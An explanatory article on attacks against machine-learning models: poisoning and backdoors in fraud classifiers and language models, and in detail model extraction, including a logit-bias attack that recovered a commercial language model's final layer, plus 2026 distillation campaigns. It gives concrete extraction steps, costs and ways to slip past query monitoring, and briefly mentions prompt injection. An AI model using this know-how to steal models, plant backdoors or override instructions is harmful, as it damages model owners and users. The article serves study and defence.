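# Model extraction, data poisoning and the security testing of machine-learning models before release

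## How a machine-learning model can be attacked

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers choose a general form for the program, and a training procedure then adjusts a set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. These numbers, called *weights* or parameters, determine what the model does. A simple model may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions. A *deployed model* is one that people or programs outside the development team use, either directly or inside a product.

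Training a model on examples gives attackers openings that ordinary programs lack. Anyone who can influence the examples can influence the model, and anyone who can send it inputs and watch the outputs can learn about its weights without seeing them. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of these systems and their dependence on data.

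### Two models and the places where outsiders reach them

Suppose a company builds a model to spot fraudulent card payments and sells online shops access to it. A shop sends the details of a payment over the internet, and the model returns either a score between 0 and 1 or only a verdict of "accept" or "block".

The company begins by collecting past payments. According to *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), these records hold raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which the system computes from the earlier history of the same card or payment terminal. Each record also needs a label, fraud or genuine. Outsiders can add to this data without breaking into anything, because every card payment creates a record. Banks retrain their detectors periodically, so a fraud that the current model accepts as genuine can end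 up in the next model's training data, as Ventura explains in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a master's thesis from Milan.

Training takes place on the company's own machines, so an outsider can interfere only through what the company brings in, such as a code library or a model trained by someone else that the company adapts. The company then evaluates the model by counting how often it correctly labels *held-out data*, a share of the records, often a fifth, that was kept out of training. Outsiders cannot directly interfere with evaluation either, but the held-out records come from the same pool as the training records. If fraudsters have planted payments in that pool, some will probably end up in both sets.

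Release lets outsiders interact with the model directly. Any shop with an account has *query access* (often called black-box access), which means it can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. Fraudsters without an account have more limited query access, since they can attempt a payment and see whether it goes through. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that the fuller kind of query access was the most common arrangement.

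A language model that learns from web text can be attacked at other points. In training it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in text from a great many websites. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No developer can read that much text or control where it comes from. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads afresh, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can put different text there. The developer then trains the model further on answers that people write or rate, and an attacker could also work through those people. Once the model is on the market, anyone with an account has query access. Outsiders have much more access if the developer publishes the weights or lets customers continue the training.

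### Threat models

Which of these openings matter depends on the attacker. A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Lunghi and colleagues wrote one for card fraud, in which fraudsters want the system to classify fraudulent payments as genuine. They may know how the system builds its features, but they do not know the weights, which change over time, or the aggregated features, which depend on a card history they have not seen. They can choose the amount of a payment but cannot change the fixed properties of the card.

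An attack on a fraud classifier does not need to be imperceptible to people, because human investigators look at only a few suspicious payments and a fraud that gets past the software has usually succeeded. Researchers developed most attacks for image recognition, where they usually assume that a person might look at the altered picture and that the alteration must therefore be imperceptible. However, each attempt at fraud is a real payment on a card that the bank may block, so fraudsters risk losing a card whenever they practise. An attacker who holds a shop's account with the scoring company can practise without that risk, since queries there do not require a card. The classifier is therefore harder for some outsiders to attack than for others, and a threat model has to specify which kind of outsider it covers.

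Attacks also differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the weights, while a black-box attacker has little beyond query access. Gray-box attacks lie between, for example where the attacker knows the features but not the weights. Security engineers usually prefer to assume full knowledge because secrets leak. Lunghi and colleagues depart from this practice. They accept that a skilled attacker could obtain almost any information, but argue that such efforts would not scale to enough fraud to threaten the system. This argument is reasonable for a bank concerned with its total losses, but much weaker when the attacker wants the weights themselves, because a single success is then enough. White-box tests also measure how well a system withstands the worst case, which Vassilev and colleagues give as the main reason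 for running them.

### The attacks

*Evasion* means changing an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*. A fraudster, for instance, might adjust the amount and timing of a purchase until its fraud score drops below the blocking threshold. Academic work on evasion relies heavily on optimisation, but real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

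*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to make the model worse overall or to change its answer on a few chosen cases. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, cites an experiment of the first kind on insurance claims, in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%. The experiment assumed an attacker who could change labels at will, which few outsiders can. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023) is more relevant to the card example. In it, Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested their poisoning attack on fraud detectors with data from two real banks and found that it worked even when the attacker had minimal knowledge of the target.

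A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. A fraud classifier with a backdoor might score payments normally but accept every payment with one odd combination of amount and merchant type. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by offering a ready-made model that contains one.

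*Model extraction*, or model stealing, means copying a model's weights or behaviour by querying it, without the owner's consent. A rival with a shop's account could send the fraud classifier many payments, record the scores, and train its own model on the payments and their scores.

Security specialists have long sorted attacks by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and these categories also fit attacks on machine-learning models if their definitions are loosened somewhat. Extraction harms confidentiality because the owner loses control of a secret. Vassilev and colleagues file it under "privacy", the more usual word in this field. An attack on integrity leaves the model working well in general but wrong in cases the attacker chooses. Availability ordinarily means that a service is running, but a model also counts as unavailable when it errs too often to be usable,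 as when a poisoned fraud classifier blocks so many honest customers that the shops switch it off. The table simplifies a scheme by Grosse and colleagues and adds targeted poisoning from the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to do | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | The training data, at least roughly; sometimes the weights | Change training records, their labels, or both | Availability |
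| Targeted poisoning | The training data, at least roughly, and the cases to be changed | Change training records | Integrity |
| Backdoor | The training data and the inputs the model meets in use; sometimes the weights | Change training records, and later put the trigger into an input | Integrity |
| White-box evasion | The weights and the inputs the model meets in use | Change an input at the time of use | Integrity |
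| Black-box evasion | The kind of input the model takes | Change an input; usually also see the output | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Little; sometimes the kind of data the model handles | Send queries and see the outputs | Confidentiality |

Of these attacks, a backdoor requires the most from the attacker, who has to act both before training and after release. Extraction requires the least, since an ordinary customer account may be enough.

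Attackers can also query a model to find out about its training data, for instance whether it included a particular person's record. Prompt injection, a related attack that many "AI security" tests cover, uses text to override the instructions that an application's designer gave to a language model.

### Attacks on the model and break-ins to the servers

A deployed model is also a file on a computer, and people can attack the computer. An intruder who downloads the weights file with a stolen password, or an employee who carries it out of the building, has an exact copy of the model. The result is the same as a perfect extraction, but the theft exploits a weakness in passwords or access rights and would work equally well on a customer database. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023),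 in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, likewise exclude denial of service, in which an attacker knocks a service offline, because it is not specific to machine learning and the usual defences apply.

In extraction, by contrast, the attacker uses the service as the company offers it, without breaking in, and each query may look like an ordinary customer's. A fraudster whose accepted payments end up in next month's training data doesn't need to break in either. Patching the servers and restricting access to the weights file would stop neither attacker. Those measures are still needed, because even a classifier that resisted every query-based attack could be stolen if its weights were stored on an unprotected disk.

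The two kinds of attack can overlap. An intruder in the company's database can flip labels, poisoning the model through a break-in. A stolen weights file, or a good enough copy from extraction, lets an attacker prepare white-box evasion offline before trying it on the real system. Some attacks are hard to classify. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off while running them, which achieves the same result as extraction by a different method. Practitioners understandably confuse the two kinds. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier interview study of small companies, which found that the boundary was "often unclear" in people's minds. As a result, a company may believe that a security review of its servers has covered its model.

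### What accuracy on held-out data measures

A company's accuracy evaluation does not measure resistance to evasion. Accuracy is the share of held-out records on which the model's output f(x) equals the correct label y. Those records come from the same source as the training data, and nobody chose them to defeat the model. Resistance to evasion is the share of records for which f(x′) = y for *every* x′ that the attacker could make from x, so the attacker needs only one variant that the model gets wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the contrast between average-case and worst-case performance, and add that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly on robustness.

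An experiment by Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, shows how far apart the two can be. They used a public set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492, or 0.17%, were frauds, and trained a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. On held-out data its accuracy was 0.99, and its recall, the share of frauds it caught, was 0.92. They then altered the frauds that the model had caught, by a standard recipe called the fast gradient sign method:

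x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error on input x with true label y, θ is the weights, and ε is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change in each feature that raises the error, and the method moves every feature by ε in that direction. In a logistic regression, this moves each feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the fraud score. With ε at 2.2, recall dropped to 0.56 while accuracy stayed at 0.99.

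The attack lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point because it turned only some 36 caught frauds into missed ones, in a test set of about 57,000 payments. A program that accepted every payment would have scored over 99.8%. Recall is the better measure when frauds are so rare, but the recall of 0.92 on clean data did not reveal the model's vulnerability either. Fok and colleagues also passed the 36 successful frauds to a random forest, a quite different type of model that had beaten the logistic regression on accuracy, precision and recall, and 34 of them got through.

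The experiment is weaker evidence about real fraudsters. The attack on the logistic regression was white-box, and it shifted 28 anonymised features that no fraudster can set directly, because each is a mathematical mixture of the underlying payment details. It is unknown whether any real payment would produce the altered values. Recall also stopped falling once ε passed 2.2. The researchers interpret this as a limit on the attack, but in a logistic regression a larger step should keep lowering the score. The plateau probably comes from the set-up, in which case the recall of 0.56 overstates the model's resistance to the attack.

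Held-out accuracy can also miss poisoning, for a different reason. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in the standard measures, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because it damages the model everywhere. But if no held-out record contains a backdoor's trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears during the evaluation. If the held-out data also contains poisoned records with false labels, agreeing with those labels raises the model's measured accuracy.

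## Copying a model by querying it

What an outsider can copy by querying a model depends on the type of model and on how much information each answer contains. An attacker can recover every weight of a simple model with a few dozen queries. With a large neural network, an attacker can usually only produce a copy that behaves much like the original. Researchers have also recovered nearly all the weights of some small neural networks and one layer from each of two commercial language models.

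### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression, such as the fraud classifier that Fok and colleagues attacked, is about the easiest target. It returns a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant called the bias. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

An attacker who chooses x and receives p can calculate the left-hand side, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others.

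Take a model with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. Three queries recover it:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Output p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Output rounded to two decimals | ln(p / (1 − p)) after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The first row gives the bias, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two rows gives the weights, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the service rounds its outputs to two decimals, the same arithmetic gives a bias of 0.490 and weights of 1.953 and −0.979, all a little over 2% too small in magnitude. Because the three numbers shrink by almost the same proportion, the copy's decisions hardly differ from the original's. If the service blocks payments with p above 0.5, the original blocks a payment when x₂ < 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy blocks it when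 x₂ < 1.994x₁ + 0.5.

Rounding causes larger errors when p is close to 0 or 1. The query (4, 0) would return 0.9998, which rounds to 1.00, so the attacker would have to compute ln(1/0), which has no finite value. An attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that score near 0.5, and can reduce the remaining error by sending more queries than there are unknowns and fitting the weights to all the results.

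Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the method worked on commercial services. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's program sends queries.) To copy two-class logistic regressions that they had trained on public datasets, they needed 41 queries on average and at most 113, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tried. They also attacked models that they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. Copying one that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train can cost almost nothing to copy.

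Services often transform inputs before applying the weights, which complicates the algebra. Amazon sorted numeric features into bins by default, so Tramèr and colleagues first had to find the bin edges by varying one feature until the output jumped. The fraud classifier would be harder to copy because it uses aggregated features from a card's history, which a rival with a shop's account cannot set directly. But if the rival uses the same card for every query and the queries do not alter its history, those features stay constant and add to the bias. The rival can then still solve the equations for the weights of the features it can vary.

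A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions about their features, offers no such equations. Many of a tree's end points have their own confidence score, so Tramèr and colleagues used the scores to identify the path each input took. They then changed one feature at a time to find the thresholds along that path. The attack took 1,150 queries to copy a tree with 26 end points from a service called BigML. They did not attack random forests, which combine many trees, but suspected that these would be harder to copy.

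Equations also exist for a neural network with a layer of hidden units between input and output, but algebra cannot solve them. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained a new network in the ordinary way, using the target's answers as examples and adjusting the weights step by step until the outputs matched. With 20 hidden units, this took 5,410 queries on average to reach over 99.9% agreement.

### Training a substitute

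Most attacks on larger models train a substitute that imitates the target, rather than trying to recover the target's original weights. The attacker chooses a set of inputs, collects the target's answers, and trains the substitute on the resulting pairs. The substitute can have a different design from the target, so the attacker does not need to know how the target is built. Developers who do this with the owner's permission call it *distillation* and use it to make small models from large ones. Campaigns to copy commercial language models use the same procedure on a much larger scale.

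How good a copy is depends on what the attacker wants it for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two measures that earlier work had often blurred. One is accuracy against the correct labels. The other is agreement with the target, mistakes included:

*fidelity* = share of inputs on which copy(x) = target(x)

A thief who wants a working product needs an accurate copy, and may prefer one that avoids some of the target's mistakes. Someone preparing an evasion attack needs the copy to reproduce those mistakes too. If two fraud classifiers are each 95% accurate, their fidelity (the share of payments on which they agree) is 100% when they misclassify the same payments and 90% when they misclassify entirely different ones.

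Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Like accuracy, it is not very informative when measured on ordinary card payments, because frauds are rare. Measuring agreement on frauds, or on payments that score near the blocking threshold, would be more informative.

Jagielski and colleagues tested an attack aimed at accuracy on an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The attackers used about 130,000 public images and replaced their labels with the target's answers. Their best substitute put 64.5% of test images in the right one of 1,000 classes, compared with 62.5% for the same training with the public labels and 84.2% for the target. The researchers counted the attack as a success because the target's answers were more useful than the public labels. They were, but the substitute was still about 20 points less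 accurate than the target, and an attacker could have achieved most of the substitute's accuracy by training on the public labels, without any queries.

The attack did much better on an easier task, reading digits in photographs of house numbers. The target was 97.4% accurate, and a substitute trained with 250 queries reached 95.8%. Using a method called semi-supervised learning, the substitute was also trained on tens of thousands of images that the attackers never sent to the target. But those were the target's own training images with the labels removed, and few real attackers would have them. A rival of the fraud company, for example, would have only the payments from its own shops.

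Jagielski and colleagues also tested how high fidelity could go. They assumed an attacker who had everything, including the training data and settings, and trained copies of a clothing classifier that was about 90% accurate. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so the copies differed. They agreed with each other on about 93.4% of test images and only 67% of adversarial examples. When the researchers fixed both sources of randomness, agreement on test images rose only to 93.7%, because of tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic.

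This figure of about 93% is not a general ceiling, although later work, including *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), cites it as the maximum that a substitute reached. In the same experiments, substitutes reached a fidelity of 97.6% on the house numbers, where the target made fewer mistakes. Limited fidelity also gives little protection against evasion. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack in which substitutes agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs, but adversarial examples prepared on the substitutes still fooled the target with high probability.

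### Recovering a neural network exactly

An attacker who wants complete fidelity has to find the weights, or others that produce the same outputs. So far this has worked mainly for networks made of *ReLU* units. Each unit, or neuron, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the model's output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which puts a kink in the graph. The attacker can work out the weights from these kinks.

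Suppose one neuron contributes 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) to the output. At its kink, the slope changes by 3 × 2 = 6 in the direction of x₁ and by 3 × 1 = 3 in the direction of x₂, so the weight on x₁ is twice the size of the weight on x₂. When both features increase together, the slope changes by 3. It would have changed by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs must be opposite. The attacker now knows that the weights are proportional to either (2, −1) or (−2, 1).

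The absolute size of a neuron's weights remains unknown, but this doesn't affect the copy's outputs, because doubling the neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves them unchanged. The attacker does need to choose between (2, −1) and (−2, 1), because the choice determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Researchers call this step sign recovery. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

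With this method, Jagielski and colleagues copied networks with a single hidden layer. Their copies of networks with 50,000 weights agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 weights, copying took about 1.2 million queries, and the copies disagreed with the originals on two images. Deeper networks are harder to copy because an attacker controls the inputs of later layers only indirectly and because small errors in the first layer grow in the next. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the problem as codebreaking, since a network, like many ciphers, alternates linear and non-linear steps and contains secret values. Cryptographers have made most of the progress since then.

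For several years, attacks that recover a network's weights from queries were less capable than they appeared. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 attack on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights. The attack recovered only the signs of the weights and assumed that an earlier method had already supplied their sizes. When Foerster and colleagues tested the complete procedure, it failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. In deep layers, the equations often contained too little information to determine the weights, and the attack treated kinks from later layers as if they came from the layer under study. After correcting both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of eight-layer networks with eight neurons per layer, using only queries. The recovered networks closely matched the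 originals on 73% of the input space.

Liu and colleagues list the strong assumptions behind the standard attack. The target is a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can send any numbers as input, and sees the raw outputs, computed at high (64-bit) precision. A service that accepts only valid payments and returns a rounded score violates several of these assumptions. In work published in 2026, researchers removed some of them, though usually one at a time.

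*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, still listed knowledge of the architecture as a requirement for extracting a model by solving equations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and begin the recovery under each guess. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer contain a string of zeros, one for each surplus neuron. The attack still needs raw outputs.

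In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied networks using only their predicted labels. Labels show where the predicted class changes, though they reveal nothing about slopes. The boundary between classes bends wherever it meets a neuron's kink, and from these bends they recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on standard sets of small images. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs, but agreement on real images may differ.

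Ito and colleagues counted about 5 billion queries for the attack on a network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for one with six, although each network has only about 14,000 weights. At 50 cents per thousand queries, the minimum Google charged in 2016 when customers sold access to their models, the larger attack would cost over $50 million. Greater depth may also bring new obstacles. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), argued that a single neuron that is always active can block the attack, because it never produces a kink. It proposed recovering the neuron's weights from their effect on deeper layers, but the later experiments could not test this because their networks contained no such neuron.

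Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the picture. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), attacks on such networks appeared in 2026. Some of these attacks need only the network's labels if it condenses its intermediate results by averaging. If the network keeps the maximum instead, the attacker still needs raw outputs.

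These attacks are far from working on a commercial language model, for several reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues give in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Language models take tokens as input, and an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount to measure how the output responds. The models also use activation functions other than ReLU and components that the attacks cannot handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger.

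### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore began at the other end, with the final layer. For each next token, a language model computes a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W that has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a list of l scores, called logits:

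z = W·g

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The open model LLaMA 7B, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

This difference in size leaks information. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the h columns of W. If h were 2, then after two independent answers every further answer would be some combination of those two, however large the vocabulary. In general, an attacker who sends n different prompts and places the answers side by side gets a matrix

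Q = W·H

where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, which is the number of its columns that do not follow from the others, cannot exceed h. With more than h varied prompts it will almost always equal h. The attacker learns the hidden width by counting.

Computers round numbers, so in practice no column follows exactly from the others. The attack therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as Q = UΣVᵀ. The values in Σ measure how much the answers vary along each independent direction. Real directions have much larger values than rounding noise, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Among six open models, the only sizeable miss was on GPT-2 Small, where the attack gave 757 instead of 768. Inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

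The decomposition also yields the layer itself, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G, because UΣ = W·G. The outputs cannot fully determine G, because a model with final layer W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹·g would return the same scores.

No provider returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a *logit bias* to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token R that would otherwise have come first. Softmax subtracts the same normalising term from every log-probability y, so the term cancels out in a difference:

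z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query thus revealed four scores relative to R, and repeating the query with other tokens gave the rest of the list. Finding the width h alone requires scores for only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, this takes about 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or a million, queries.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right.

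| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the final layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. After they corrected for the scrambling, the typical error per weight was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Another team had found the same weakness independently and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000.

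The final layer is a small part of a model. It holds 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, about 2% of the total, and 0.4% of the weights in the 65-billion-weight version. The attack reveals nothing about the layers beneath, which perform most of the model's computation, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach them or any immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They regarded the result as proof that exact extraction from a commercial language model was possible. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) restates the attack in terms of differential geometry and extends the analysis one layer deeper, but acknowledges that the geometry yields nothing that standard tools could not.

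OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. A provider can stop it by removing the logit bias, but some customers use that feature to keep a model's output within a fixed format. A milder step is to forbid using it together with log-probabilities. An attacker can then still raise the bias on a token until it becomes the model's first choice and infer the score from the bias required, but this took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of one. The researchers' blog post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* dates their discovery of the method to 2020, which suggests that a weakness of this kind can go unnoticed for years.

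### Defences and their weaknesses

Owners can reveal less in each answer, allow fewer queries, look for suspicious queries, or watermark the model so that they can recognise a copy.

Rounding the returned probabilities is the mildest way to reveal less information. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack on logistic regressions with several classes and found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one given only labels. Rounding is much more effective against the exact recovery of neural networks, which depends on tiny differences between outputs. Jagielski and colleagues say that rounding-like changes to the probabilities would break their attack on networks with one hidden layer. Adding random noise to the outputs has a similar effect, but honest customers also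 receive the noise.

A service can also withhold probabilities and return only "accept" or "block". For a logistic regression, this multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by about 50. The models that Tramèr and colleagues had copied with 41 queries took about 2,050 without probabilities, or 827 for 99% agreement. An extra thousand queries will not deter a shop that sends that many payments in a day. The increase is far greater for a neural network, and the attack by Ito and colleagues took billions of queries. Labels alone can now reveal the weights of a small trained deep network, so such networks are protected only by the amount of work the attack takes. Withholding probabilities also makes the service less useful to customers, since a shop that receives only a verdict cannot set its own threshold or send borderline payments to a human investigator.

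A limit on queries stops an attack only if the attack needs more queries than an honest customer does. A cap of a million queries a month would prevent the exact recovery of all but the smallest networks, but it would not protect a logistic regression with 30 features, whose weights an attacker can recover with 31 queries. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that a provider would have to pool the queries of all its users to detect this, at some risk to their privacy.

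Providers can also watch for queries that no ordinary customer would send. Exact recovery is easy to notice in principle, because it requires random inputs and long series of almost identical ones. Substitute training is harder to detect. If the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance from real data, no query depends on earlier answers, and Jagielski and colleagues note that such attacks bypass this type of detection. For example, a rival who submitted last year's genuine payments would look like a shop checking its records. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers have often defeated the detectors that researchers have proposed.

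Watermarking aims to prove copying after it has happened, not to prevent it. The owner trains the model to give odd, prearranged answers to a few secret inputs, and treats a suspect model that gives the same answers as a copy. The owner must find the suspect model and query it, which is impossible if the thief keeps it private, for instance to prepare evasion attacks. The copy may also lack the watermark. Exact recovery would reproduce it, but a substitute learns the target's behaviour mainly on inputs like those the attacker sent. In the clothing experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, agreement fell from 93% on ordinary images to about 60% on random ones, and a substitute could likewise fail to learn the answers to secret inputs that look nothing like normal data. Answers to inputs closer to normal data would be more likely to carry over, but real customers could then receive the prearranged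 wrong answers.

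## Large-scale distillation of language models

Companies that copy commercial language models use substitute training on a much larger scale than the researchers who first tested it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this.

### How answers become training data

The company usually starts with a model of its own that writes fluent text but solves fewer problems than the target. Researchers call the target the teacher and the company's model the student. Each training record consists of a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, which is a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The student reads the prompt and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

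L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens in the answer. If the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token that the teacher produced, that token adds 0.69 to L. If it assigns 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most on the tokens it was unlikely to produce.

Like any substitute model, the student copies the teacher's behaviour rather than its weights, and training it requires only the teacher's text. It improves at the skills the teacher's answers demonstrate, mainly on prompts like those the company sent, so a company that wants a good programming model will send programming tasks. The teacher's safety training may not carry over, because a company collecting useful answers has no reason to collect refusals.

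Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A student usually learns more from this *reasoning trace* than from the answer. One problem in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) asks how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The final answer, 999,000, gives the student a number to imitate but no method. The trace explains that a year has three four-month periods, so he drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. The student can reuse each of these steps in other problems.

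A strong model can also help with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The strong model can provide both the large supply of problems this requires and a way to grade the attempts.

### The accusations

The first reports came in February 2026. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its model Gemini, according to the legal news site Lawfare. OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

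The most detailed account that month was *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. It accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid this use. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach.

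In September, Anthropic widened the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted since December 2025. By far the largest attack, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At its peak, this campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

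| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's report | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February | Reasoning, graded answers, censored versions of replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September | Capabilities for its Qwen models |

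The Alibaba figure is about nine times the February total. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it finds. The September report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on its replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information.

A White House memorandum had addressed the matter in April. On September 8, two days before Anthropic's second report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the activity to late 2024 or earlier. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably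 aware of it. They also describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

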